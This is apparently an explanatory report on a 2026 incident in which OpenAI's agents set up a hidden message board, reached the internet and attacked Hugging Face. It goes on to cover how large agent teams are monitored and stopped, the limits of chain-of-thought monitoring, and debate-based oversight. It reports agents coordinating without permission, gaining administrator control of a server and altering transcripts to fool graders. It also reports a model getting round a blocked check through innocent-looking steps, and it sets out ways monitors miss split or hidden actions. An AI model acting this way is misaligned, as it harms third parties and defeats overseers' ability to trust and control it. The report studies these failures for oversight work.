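OpenAI's agents also set up a message board on one of the company's own servers. OpenAI had developed the agents and ran both them and the server, so it could read everything they wrote and stop them at any time. It began stopping them on 19 July 2026, nearly eight weeks after one of its teams noticed the board. By then some of the agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

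### How agents in separate sandboxes made contact

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes and usually intends each agent to work alone. Agents often need to install software, so the company gave them a package server, which holds copies of software packages and downloads new ones when needed. Many agents used the same server and could leave files on it as well as fetch them, which made an improvised space possible.

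On 12 May, an agent in training couldn't get a file it needed for its task. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agent guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI thinks they got the idea from a different part of their training, in which agents learn to work in teams through an official collaboration tool.

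By July, the agents on the board were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. To pass a task, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards switched off, to measure its models' full ability. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved, and the test's creators suspect that some of those are impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

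Between 8 and 13 July, agents got out onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and a few accounts on other companies' services. About 95 per cent of these agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Most of the attackers mainly wanted to find out at Hugging Face how a scoring program worked so that they could fool it, rather than to find answers to their tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents already knew how to produce flags without doing the tasks. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the program would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had got in the wrong way.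 OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

### When OpenAI could have stopped them

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. The agents were still in training, so whoever ran the training could presumably have stopped it. OpenAI has not named the team or explained whom it told. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report, OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs. The most likely explanation is that the news never reached anyone who saw it as a reason to stop the training.

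This was probably the best chance, because the board was only two weeks old and the training continued. During one of the training runs behind the experimental model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes training reinforced the habit and made agents more likely to think later of using the package server as a message board. Stopping a test ends contact among the agents taking it but can't undo what the model learned in earlier training.

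On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to agents that were taking the ExploitGym test and using the package server as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, so it went on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff "determined" this, which would mean they made the decision. OpenAI's account says they "advised" it, so someone else may have had the final say.

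OpenAI has not explained the advice. Signs of hacking may have looked normal because the agents were supposed to be hacking. The same alert about agents filling in spreadsheets might have caused more alarm. But the message board was not part of the test, and agents with separate tasks had no permitted reason to talk to one another. The responders had found the evidence that best distinguished this case from a normal test but apparently didn't treat it as important.

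The next chance came late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of the package server made it crash. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and replaced it with a rebuilt server. The new server started out empty, so the repair unintentionally removed the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response were unaware of the board and of how much the agents' contact mattered. The responders of 27 June had already known about the board.

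The leaders therefore treated the problem as a server fault. Once staff had fixed the flaws they knew about, OpenAI allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. The first agents that Wijk and colleagues could trace started at about 21:00 UTC that day. By 16:01 the next day, agents had a message board on the new server.

Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August, after OpenAI staff had spoken at a security conference, that the company discovered the messages in early July and took away the agents' ability to post. OpenAI's later account differs, and it is more believable because it follows a longer investigation and makes the company look worse. The difference matters because staff who had closed the board on purpose would have had a reason to check whether the agents opened another.

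Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the new board for eleven days. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' part in the attack until a week after it happened.

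The decisive alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, concerned unusual account activity inside OpenAI and at first had no apparent link to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI publicly admitted its agents' involvement on 21 July.

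The attack had already weakened around 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once. By early that morning, all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had gone. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some unknown outside process killed the agents. Activity on the board then fell, partly because the agents had found little of use at Hugging Face. Losing the coordinators, apparently by accident, seems to have hindered the attack more than wiping the board, which had delayed agents for less than a day.

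OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the shorter account it wrote that they "should have". The events of 27 June support the stronger wording, because by then staff had found the board, identified the test and considered stopping it.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They worked from a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chain of thought.

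The researchers didn't have most of those transcripts at first. For the first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the board and checked whether they had transcripts from the agents that wrote them. Few of the messages about the attack had a matching transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

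For the third visit, OpenAI supplied all the ExploitGym transcripts from the main days of the incident that mentioned the board. The researchers repeated their test, traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and matched six more to a likely author. They estimated that they now had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Other investigators could use the same check whenever they have two records of the same events. It mattered here because the researchers did not discover until the third visit that agents had altered their transcripts.

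OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Many acknowledged in their chain of thought that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it.

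The researchers also searched the transcripts for agents that had thought of alerting a person. They found between three and six, none of which did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others noted they had no way to reach anyone. A clear reporting channel might have helped the second group, but no agent tried to find one. OpenAI does quote a few agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

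There was so much material that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's attempt to deceive Hugging Face without making clear that the attempt was malicious. Since some of the attackers had run on the same model, the researchers couldn't rule out that their own assistants were misleading them.

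These problems affect some findings more than others. The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly reliable, because it came from a simple text search. The figure of 700 attackers depends on a model's judgement about what counts as taking part, and so do the findings about motives. The researchers didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' chain of thought, while the private version had more than a hundred. The researchers said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions.

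The agreed scope limited what the researchers could show about oversight more than the redactions did. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies, and everything before 26 June and after 13 July. Nearly all the public evidence about the missed chances therefore comes from OpenAI itself. The researchers saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. OpenAI wrote that it had preserved the old server's storage, so a later investigation might recover more. Forlini notes that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents.

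### Altered transcripts and unaffected logs

Some agents expected a program to read their transcripts, so they altered parts of them to show something other than what had happened. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests, and they found no case in which an agent had changed an entry after the system recorded it. They expected the true share to be somewhat higher because their search had missed some known cases, and they couldn't rule out subtler changes.

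OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This appears to contradict the researchers, who found the alterations in transcripts OpenAI had given them.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a separate record that agents couldn't reach. But OpenAI has not described such a record, and the researchers guessed that a scoring model would have used transcripts like theirs. Both could also be true if OpenAI meant only that agents had failed to change existing entries. In that case, an unaltered log could still contain a false result and mislead anyone who relied on it about what the agent had done.

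OpenAI's statement is wrong if it means that the company's monitors always had a true account of the agents' actions, and if those monitors read the same transcripts as the researchers. The researchers could not settle this because they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their scope.

The alterations probably wouldn't have fooled a careful monitor in this case. The agents wrote openly in their chain of thought about what they were doing, and they showed no interest in changing that reasoning. They seem to have assumed that the scoring program would ignore it. That assumption made them easier to monitor, but agents that expect someone to read their reasoning may be less open.

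A record kept at a gateway outside the sandboxes would be safer than the message board's own record, which OpenAI copied on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the server to edit it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the record in any important way, but couldn't be certain.

### Testing the monitors after the fact

Before the attack, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but they didn't run on these evaluations. OpenAI later tested its monitors on records of the incident and concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

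The result is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans so openly, but it probably overstates how well the monitors would do against an incident nobody has seen before. OpenAI had used its investigation of this incident to improve its monitors' recall for the kinds of behaviour involved. It has not made clear how many of those improvements are in its current system, but it expanded that system after the attack. A monitor adjusted to catch a particular case will usually catch it. The operators of ClueBot NG, Wikipedia's vandalism bot, avoid this problem by setting its threshold on edits kept out of its training.

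OpenAI also didn't publish a false positive rate. Suppose it starts 30,000 agents on a test and 1,200 of them use a forbidden message board. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would raise 288 false alarms, which would take responders 144 hours to check at half an hour each. The rate could well be higher in a hacking test, where harmless transcripts are full of talk about breaking into software.

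A fairer test would fix the monitor's settings first and then apply it to incidents its designers had not used, mixed with ordinary runs. The transcripts behind DseWiki might work, if OpenAI hasn't already used them to improve the monitors. The company could then report recall and the false positive rate.

Agents started the new board about two and a half days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. An alarm "more than a day" before the break-in could have come soon after the first message or more than a day later. It would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert and investigated it correctly, but let the test continue.

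OpenAI reports a similar result for the safeguards on its public products. When it repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some preliminary experiments. OpenAI designed this test after the incident too, but such a large drop still suggests that leaving safeguards out of an internal test can greatly increase the risk, even when the test is meant to measure what a model can do without them.

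### The remedies of August 2026

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. For its more powerful Astra models, the requirement covers all use with tools. This closes the gap that left the ExploitGym agents unmonitored.

OpenAI also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying, and the most serious alerts page people at any hour. If those people can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

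Under the 30-minute rule, responders would have needed a reason to let the 27 June test continue, whereas at the time they apparently needed a reason to stop it. They could hardly have called the alert a false positive after tracing it to a forbidden message board. The rule could also have helped on 19 July, when more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. But it may not have covered either alert, because both came from a security tool and OpenAI describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI plans a broader procedure that would treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate, whether a program or an employee noticed it.

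A pause within half an hour would have caught the group while it was small, since only 53 agents had posted on July's main board three hours after its first message. However, false alarms will sometimes interrupt tests involving thousands of agents. If that happens often, responders may become too quick to dismiss alerts.

OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it extended its arrangements in November. The rules on restarting may matter as much as those on stopping, because in early July OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests and then resumed them without anyone in charge understanding what the agents had been doing.

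OpenAI has also removed the package server from the sandboxes and is tightening their isolation. To address why the agents behaved as they did, it is training them to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. The training is important because the agents had more than one place to talk. Wijk and colleagues found that the same agents had used other parts of the server and outside services, and OpenAI's agents had also used DseWiki.

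None of this would necessarily restrain executives who want a test to go ahead. On 29 September, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The Times had seen the messages, but its claim that OpenAI added no new security measures comes from workers who spoke anonymously. The 30-minute rule covers what on-call staff do when a monitor raises an alarm, but the employees were worried about whether tests would be properly monitored at all, and OpenAI still decides that.

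## Monitoring large agent teams inside AI companies

A company can record everything its agents do and stop them at any time if it trains the model, runs the agents and owns the servers where they meet. OpenAI could do both in July 2026 but was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on the hacking test. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of how they oversee large numbers of agents. Anthropic's account covers one experiment, in which 1,000 agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers all the company's most capable models, from training to public release.

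### Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents

The agents wrote their proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, made one agent the lead and told the other 999 to expect work from it. An earlier team directed by a researcher had needed 11 days. This team finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher's guidance, though the software around the agents sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left.

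According to Martin, the agents could connect to anything outside their sandboxes only through an external gateway, and this included the shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes. Anthropic could therefore see all contact between agents, as long as no agent escaped its sandbox. The package server that OpenAI's agents shared in July was a less obvious place to look for conversations.

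Proving a theorem is easier to oversee than most work. The agents needed nothing from the internet, and a grader checked each proof they submitted, so they would have had trouble passing off a false one. A team that negotiates contracts might need the internet, and no program can check a contract the way Lean checks a proof.

A correct result also doesn't show that agents behaved well while producing it. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents three times on each of 77 tasks and recorded every program they started, file they opened and host they contacted. Among tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18 per cent of cases and read the grading files in 7 per cent.

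### How an automated monitor works

Researchers in AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely from models that may be untrustworthy, proposed the kind of automated monitor these companies now use. Such a monitor can read an agent's actions, messages to other agents and chain of thought. OpenAI's monitor also uses activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces each word or part of a word.

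OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five stages: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human response. A probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns in the activations and uses little enough compute to run on every token. When it finds a possible problem, more capable programs that use more compute examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), they look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

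OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored models. For a team of 10,000 agents, that is about as much as another 2,000 agents would use.

Each stage reads only what the previous one passed on, so the error rates of two stages multiply:

overall false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

overall recall = r₁ × r₂

Here f₂ and r₂ are the second stage's rates on the cases it receives. If a probe flags 2 per cent of harmless messages and the reviewing model wrongly confirms 5 per cent of those, only 0.1 per cent of harmless messages reach a person. But if each stage catches 90 per cent of the harmful messages it receives, together they catch only 81 per cent. The reviewer can correct the probe's false alarms but never receives the cases the probe missed, so it makes sense to set the probe's threshold low and make the reviewer strict.

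Bühler and colleagues point out that a language model reviewing a transcript may overlook details, and that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead it. Hostile text is a particular worry in a team, where much of what an agent reads comes from other agents.

Their own system avoids the problem by applying fixed rules to what programs do, such as raising an alert whenever a program reads a private key. It detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs, but 50 runs are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. A monitor that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of runs would still have about a one in 13 chance of raising no false alarms in 50 runs.

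### From an alert to a stop

OpenAI's response depends on what the monitor finds and where the agent is working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this works in employees' own sessions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese report on the November document, describes the automatic stop for research models.

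| What the monitor finds | What happens |
|---|---|
| A possible problem | A more capable program examines it |
| Signs that an employee's agent is getting round the user's instructions or a safety limit | The monitor can pause the session, and the employee decides whether it may continue |
| A likely breach of a critical security boundary | The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and the 30-minute rule for pausing applies |
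| A research model has reached the internet | The system pages security staff and stops the job automatically |

OpenAI built a central system called Control Room to stop research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system works on the servers that run the models, so researchers don't need to put a stop function in their own programs. 日本時事新聞 attributes the delay to permission checks, whose results the servers store for a short time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

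If Control Room fails, the most capable research models stop producing output, so disabling it would not help an agent keep working. However, an ordinary fault in Control Room can also interrupt research.

Some of Anthropic's agents reached 30 requests a second when they flooded a job queue. At that rate, one agent could send 1,050 more requests in 35 seconds. Halting a model's output also doesn't end a program the agent has already started.

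But people can take much longer than 35 seconds to decide. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. The 30-minute rule was already a month old, so either it didn't cover this alert or staff overran it by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of barriers.

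Automatically stopping such a job avoids waiting for a decision. This suits the case because frontier training now runs without internet access, so a research model that reaches the internet almost never has a good reason. Automatic stopping is less suited to messages between agents, because most of them are part of the work.

Control Room covers research. When employees start using a model in their daily work, its agents can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on the model's own behaviour, on classifiers and on monitoring. Stopping an agent also becomes riskier, because an agent stopped halfway through changing a live system may leave that system broken.

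### How much there is to read

Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the hidden message board at OpenAI. A person who read one every ten seconds would need:

70,000 × 10 seconds = 700,000 seconds ≈ 194 hours

Reading all the messages would take one person nearly five working weeks. The attack on Hugging Face ended about five days after the board opened, so even someone who read day and night would have read at most two-thirds of them by then.

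In little more than a day, the Fermat team's agents produced about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the earlier team's roughly 6 billion. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100,000 hours to read them all, which is more than eleven years without a break.

A program can read at that speed, but people still have to check its alerts. Suppose a team permitted to communicate sends 70,000 harmless messages. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would raise 70 alerts. Checking them at half an hour each would take 35 hours, which a few people could manage. If the team also sent seven harmful messages and the monitor caught them all, ten out of eleven alerts would still be false, the same base-rate problem that bot detectors have.

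The number of alerts grows with the size of the team. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each agent had sent about 58 messages, as the agents on the hidden board did, the same monitor would have raised about 580 false alarms.

The number of false alarms also depends on what the monitor judges. If each of 1,000 agents runs one command a minute and the monitor judges every command, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent produces one false alarm a minute, or about 1,700 over the 28.7 hours of the Fermat run. This may be acceptable if a false alarm only blocks a command and the agent can try another, but nobody could work through them all if each one paged a person.

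### Actions, transcripts and networks

A monitor can judge single actions, whole transcripts or the network of contacts between agents.

| Unit | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | A forbidden command, before it runs | Harm that builds up over several steps, and effects hidden inside one command |
| Whole transcript | One agent's plan, and steps that add up to something forbidden | Harm divided among agents |
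| Network | Forbidden contact, and work that is harmful only in combination | What an agent does alone, and contact through a channel that nobody records |

Suppose a company lets its accounting agents pay bills of up to £10,000 without asking a person. A bill arrives for £45,000, and to finish the job, an agent pays it in five instalments of £9,000. Each payment is within the limit, so a monitor that checks payments one at a time would find nothing wrong, but one that reads the agent's whole transcript would have evidence that all five went to the same supplier, and perhaps the agent's reasoning for splitting the bill.

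If a lead agent instead gives one instalment to each of five helpers, each helper's transcript contains one ordinary payment, and only the lead's transcript shows the plan. The same split can also happen without a lead. One agent pays £9,000 and records £36,000 as outstanding in a shared ledger. The next agent finds the balance, pays what it is allowed to pay and updates the ledger, and three more do the same. None of them planned to get round the limit or sent another agent a message. No transcript shows misconduct, so a monitor has to add up the payments for each bill across all the agents.

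After problems with a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows each run and judges the whole transcript instead of single actions. OpenAI describes how, when an automatic check blocked one of the model's actions, the model reached the same result through steps that each looked acceptable.

OpenAI then tested the monitor by repeating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The safeguards' designers already knew the cases, as they did in the company's later test on records of the Hugging Face attack. The low-severity rating is also debatable. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter some that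 belonged to other employees. It did no damage, but this is the kind of early sign that OpenAI failed to act on before July.

A transcript can also leave out much of what an agent did. Bühler and colleagues point out that if an agent runs a script that reads a folder of passwords and uploads them, the transcript records one command but not which files the script read or which hosts it contacted. They therefore record activity from outside the agent, in the operating system. This shows what every program did, including programs the agent started without knowing what they would do.

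Monitoring the network is easiest when agents have no permission to communicate, as on OpenAI's message board, because any contact is then a warning sign. In a team, dividing a task into parts is normal. The lead of the Fermat team divided the task among 999 helpers, so a monitor that flagged every divided task would have flagged the whole project. A team's monitor has to judge what the parts would accomplish together, which requires knowing what the team is supposed to be doing.

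Monitoring also has to track which agents have read which notes. A note in a shared database has no named recipient, and 1,000 agents make 499,500 possible pairs that could exchange information this way. The gateway in the Fermat experiment carried both read and write requests to the database, so a log there could show which agents had seen a note before they acted on it.

Agents may also leave the official channel for ordinary reasons. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which agents building a spreadsheet together were supposed to use only local files. A fault kept them from reading one another's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-sharing site. A monitor would have missed this if it read only their official messages, but could have caught it by recording network traffic.

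### Do people still exercise control?

A person supervising 1,000 agents over an eight-hour shift would have about 29 seconds for each. OpenAI accepts that agents in training take many actions that nobody looks at individually. 日本時事新聞 lists this among the company's reasons for strict isolation during research, along with the size of its agent teams and the models' unfinished safety training.

Employees who use agents in their own work see more of what happens, but they may stop paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to approve an agent's requests stop looking closely at what they approve. It also cites a study in which experienced software developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Relying on tests in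 this way is risky, since Bühler and colleagues found unrelated activity behind passing tests in 18 per cent of cases.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising automated systems weakens the skills it requires. They draw on a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is to take over when it fails. Their position paper reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from people using a single chatbot or coding agent, so it doesn't measure how well anyone supervises hundreds of agents. But a larger team produces more to read and approve, so there is little reason to expect supervisors of teams to do better.

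OpenAI has tried to send fewer decisions to people. It generally requires employees who use Codex, its coding agent, to run a program called Auto-Review, which picks out potentially risky operations and sends them back to the user. The monitor for long-running sessions was deliberately cautious at first, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. Fewer interruptions should make people take each one more seriously, but they also give people less practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described. A company could compensate by mixing staged incidents with the real alerts, which would also show how many of the staged incidents its staff catch.

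When an alert does reach an employee, the person who decides whether the agent may continue is usually the one who wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues criticise this double role. For a serious alert, it would be safer to have someone with no stake in the task decide.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". Two incidents at OpenAI support this warning. On 27 June, staff understood an alert but let the test continue, and on 20 September they took two and a half hours to stop a job. In both cases, they noticed the problem quickly and had the means to intervene. At this scale, human control consists mainly of setting limits before a run and deciding how to respond to the few alerts that reach people. Those decisions have been slow, and OpenAI has not yet shown that Control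 Room makes them faster.

### How far monitors can rely on chain of thought

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning depends on the agent writing down what it intends. In the known cases from 2026, agents often did. Those that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans openly, and OpenAI's long-running model stated, in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was getting around a check. But an agent that successfully hid its intentions would probably not be among the known cases.

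The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said a model's reasoning does not always give a true picture of its motives. OpenAI therefore tests how easy each model is to monitor, both during training and before release. A model that writes down its intention to cheat scores better on these tests than one that cheats without mentioning it.

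Training could make this worse. If a company penalised agents whenever a monitor flagged their reasoning, they might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving the same way. The monitor would raise fewer alerts, and the company could mistake this for better behaviour.

Alarming reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but harmless-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains serious misconduct, and the chain of thought reveals it in 80 per cent of those cases. About one in 5,000 of the transcripts with harmless-looking reasoning would then contain misconduct. If agents become less open and their reasoning reveals only 20 per cent of cases, the figure rises to about one in 1,250, which is hardly better than the one in 1,000 expected without reading the reasoning.

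Chain of thought is readable enough for now to be worth monitoring, and it would have exposed the July attack, but it is too uncertain to be the only thing a monitor reads. Anthropic and OpenAI can read the reasoning of their own models. Companies that run agents on another developer's model may not be able to, because some providers return the reasoning only in encrypted form, as Bühler and colleagues note.

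## Whether scalable oversight methods work in open groups of agents

A monitor that is less capable than an agent may read everything the agent writes and still be unable to tell whether something is wrong. Scalable oversight methods address this problem by letting a weaker overseer, either a person or a less capable model, judge a stronger system's work, usually with help from other AI. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on one or two models controlled by a single organisation, so the methods may not suit a forum where anyone's agents can come and go.

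### How debate works

The best known of these methods is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss. In many later experiments, researchers assigned the models opposite answers to defend. A company can use the verdicts as rewards to train a model, which can then answer questions without a debate.

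Irving and colleagues expected the honest debater to win because they thought it was harder to lie than to refute a lie, since the opponent needs to find only one flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has written a long piece of code. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the company uses, which a human judge can check without understanding the rest of the code.

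Debate can settle very large questions because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰. One model states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks the half it disputes, and the first model splits that half in the same way. After 20 divisions they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

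To see how far this could go in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can answer questions in the complexity class P. If a model proposes a solution and the judge checks it, together they can answer questions in NP, which includes P. In a debate, the answer to a question q is yes if one model has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, it has a further statement x₂, and so on, that makes the judge say yes:

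∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Debate can answer any question in PSPACE if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

The theorem assumes that both models play perfectly, with as much computing power as they need, and that the judge applies H without error. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and left the question of whether people judge well enough to experiments. They also pointed out that the models must be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. The evidence that the judge sees must also be impossible to fake.

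Their one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits. In the debate version, an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to commit to a particular false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent when it did not.

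Later work found a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that its opponent can't find the flaw, even if both know there is one. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest model can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out their whole argument in a form that a person could judge, which loses much of the efficiency of focusing on one point.

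The 2025 version keeps that efficiency. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. To win, the prover must identify a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. A prover that has hidden a flaw too well to find it again therefore loses. The method also rejects any argument whose conclusion depends on tiny changes in the probabilities, including some correct arguments. The original proof defined this condition incorrectly, and a later version corrected the error.

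A debate can do harm even when its verdict is honest. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often choose among several true arguments that would win, and can use that choice to influence what the judge believes about something else. In their mathematical model, the extra information conveyed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without making the debater lose.

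### Reward models, critics and weak supervisors

Other methods, such as recursive reward modelling, don't need two opponents. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises it, a model learns to predict people's preferences and then gives feedback to another model in training. More capable reward models can then help train more capable systems.

A critique model points out faults in another model's work so that a person can judge it better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critique models sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

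In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers hope it will learn the intended task without copying the weaker model's mistakes.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much of this research is about producing training signals. Someone using a finished model usually has only one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. When the model argues for its answer and the judge can ask questions, researchers call this consultancy, and they often use it as a baseline for debate.

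### What the debate experiments found

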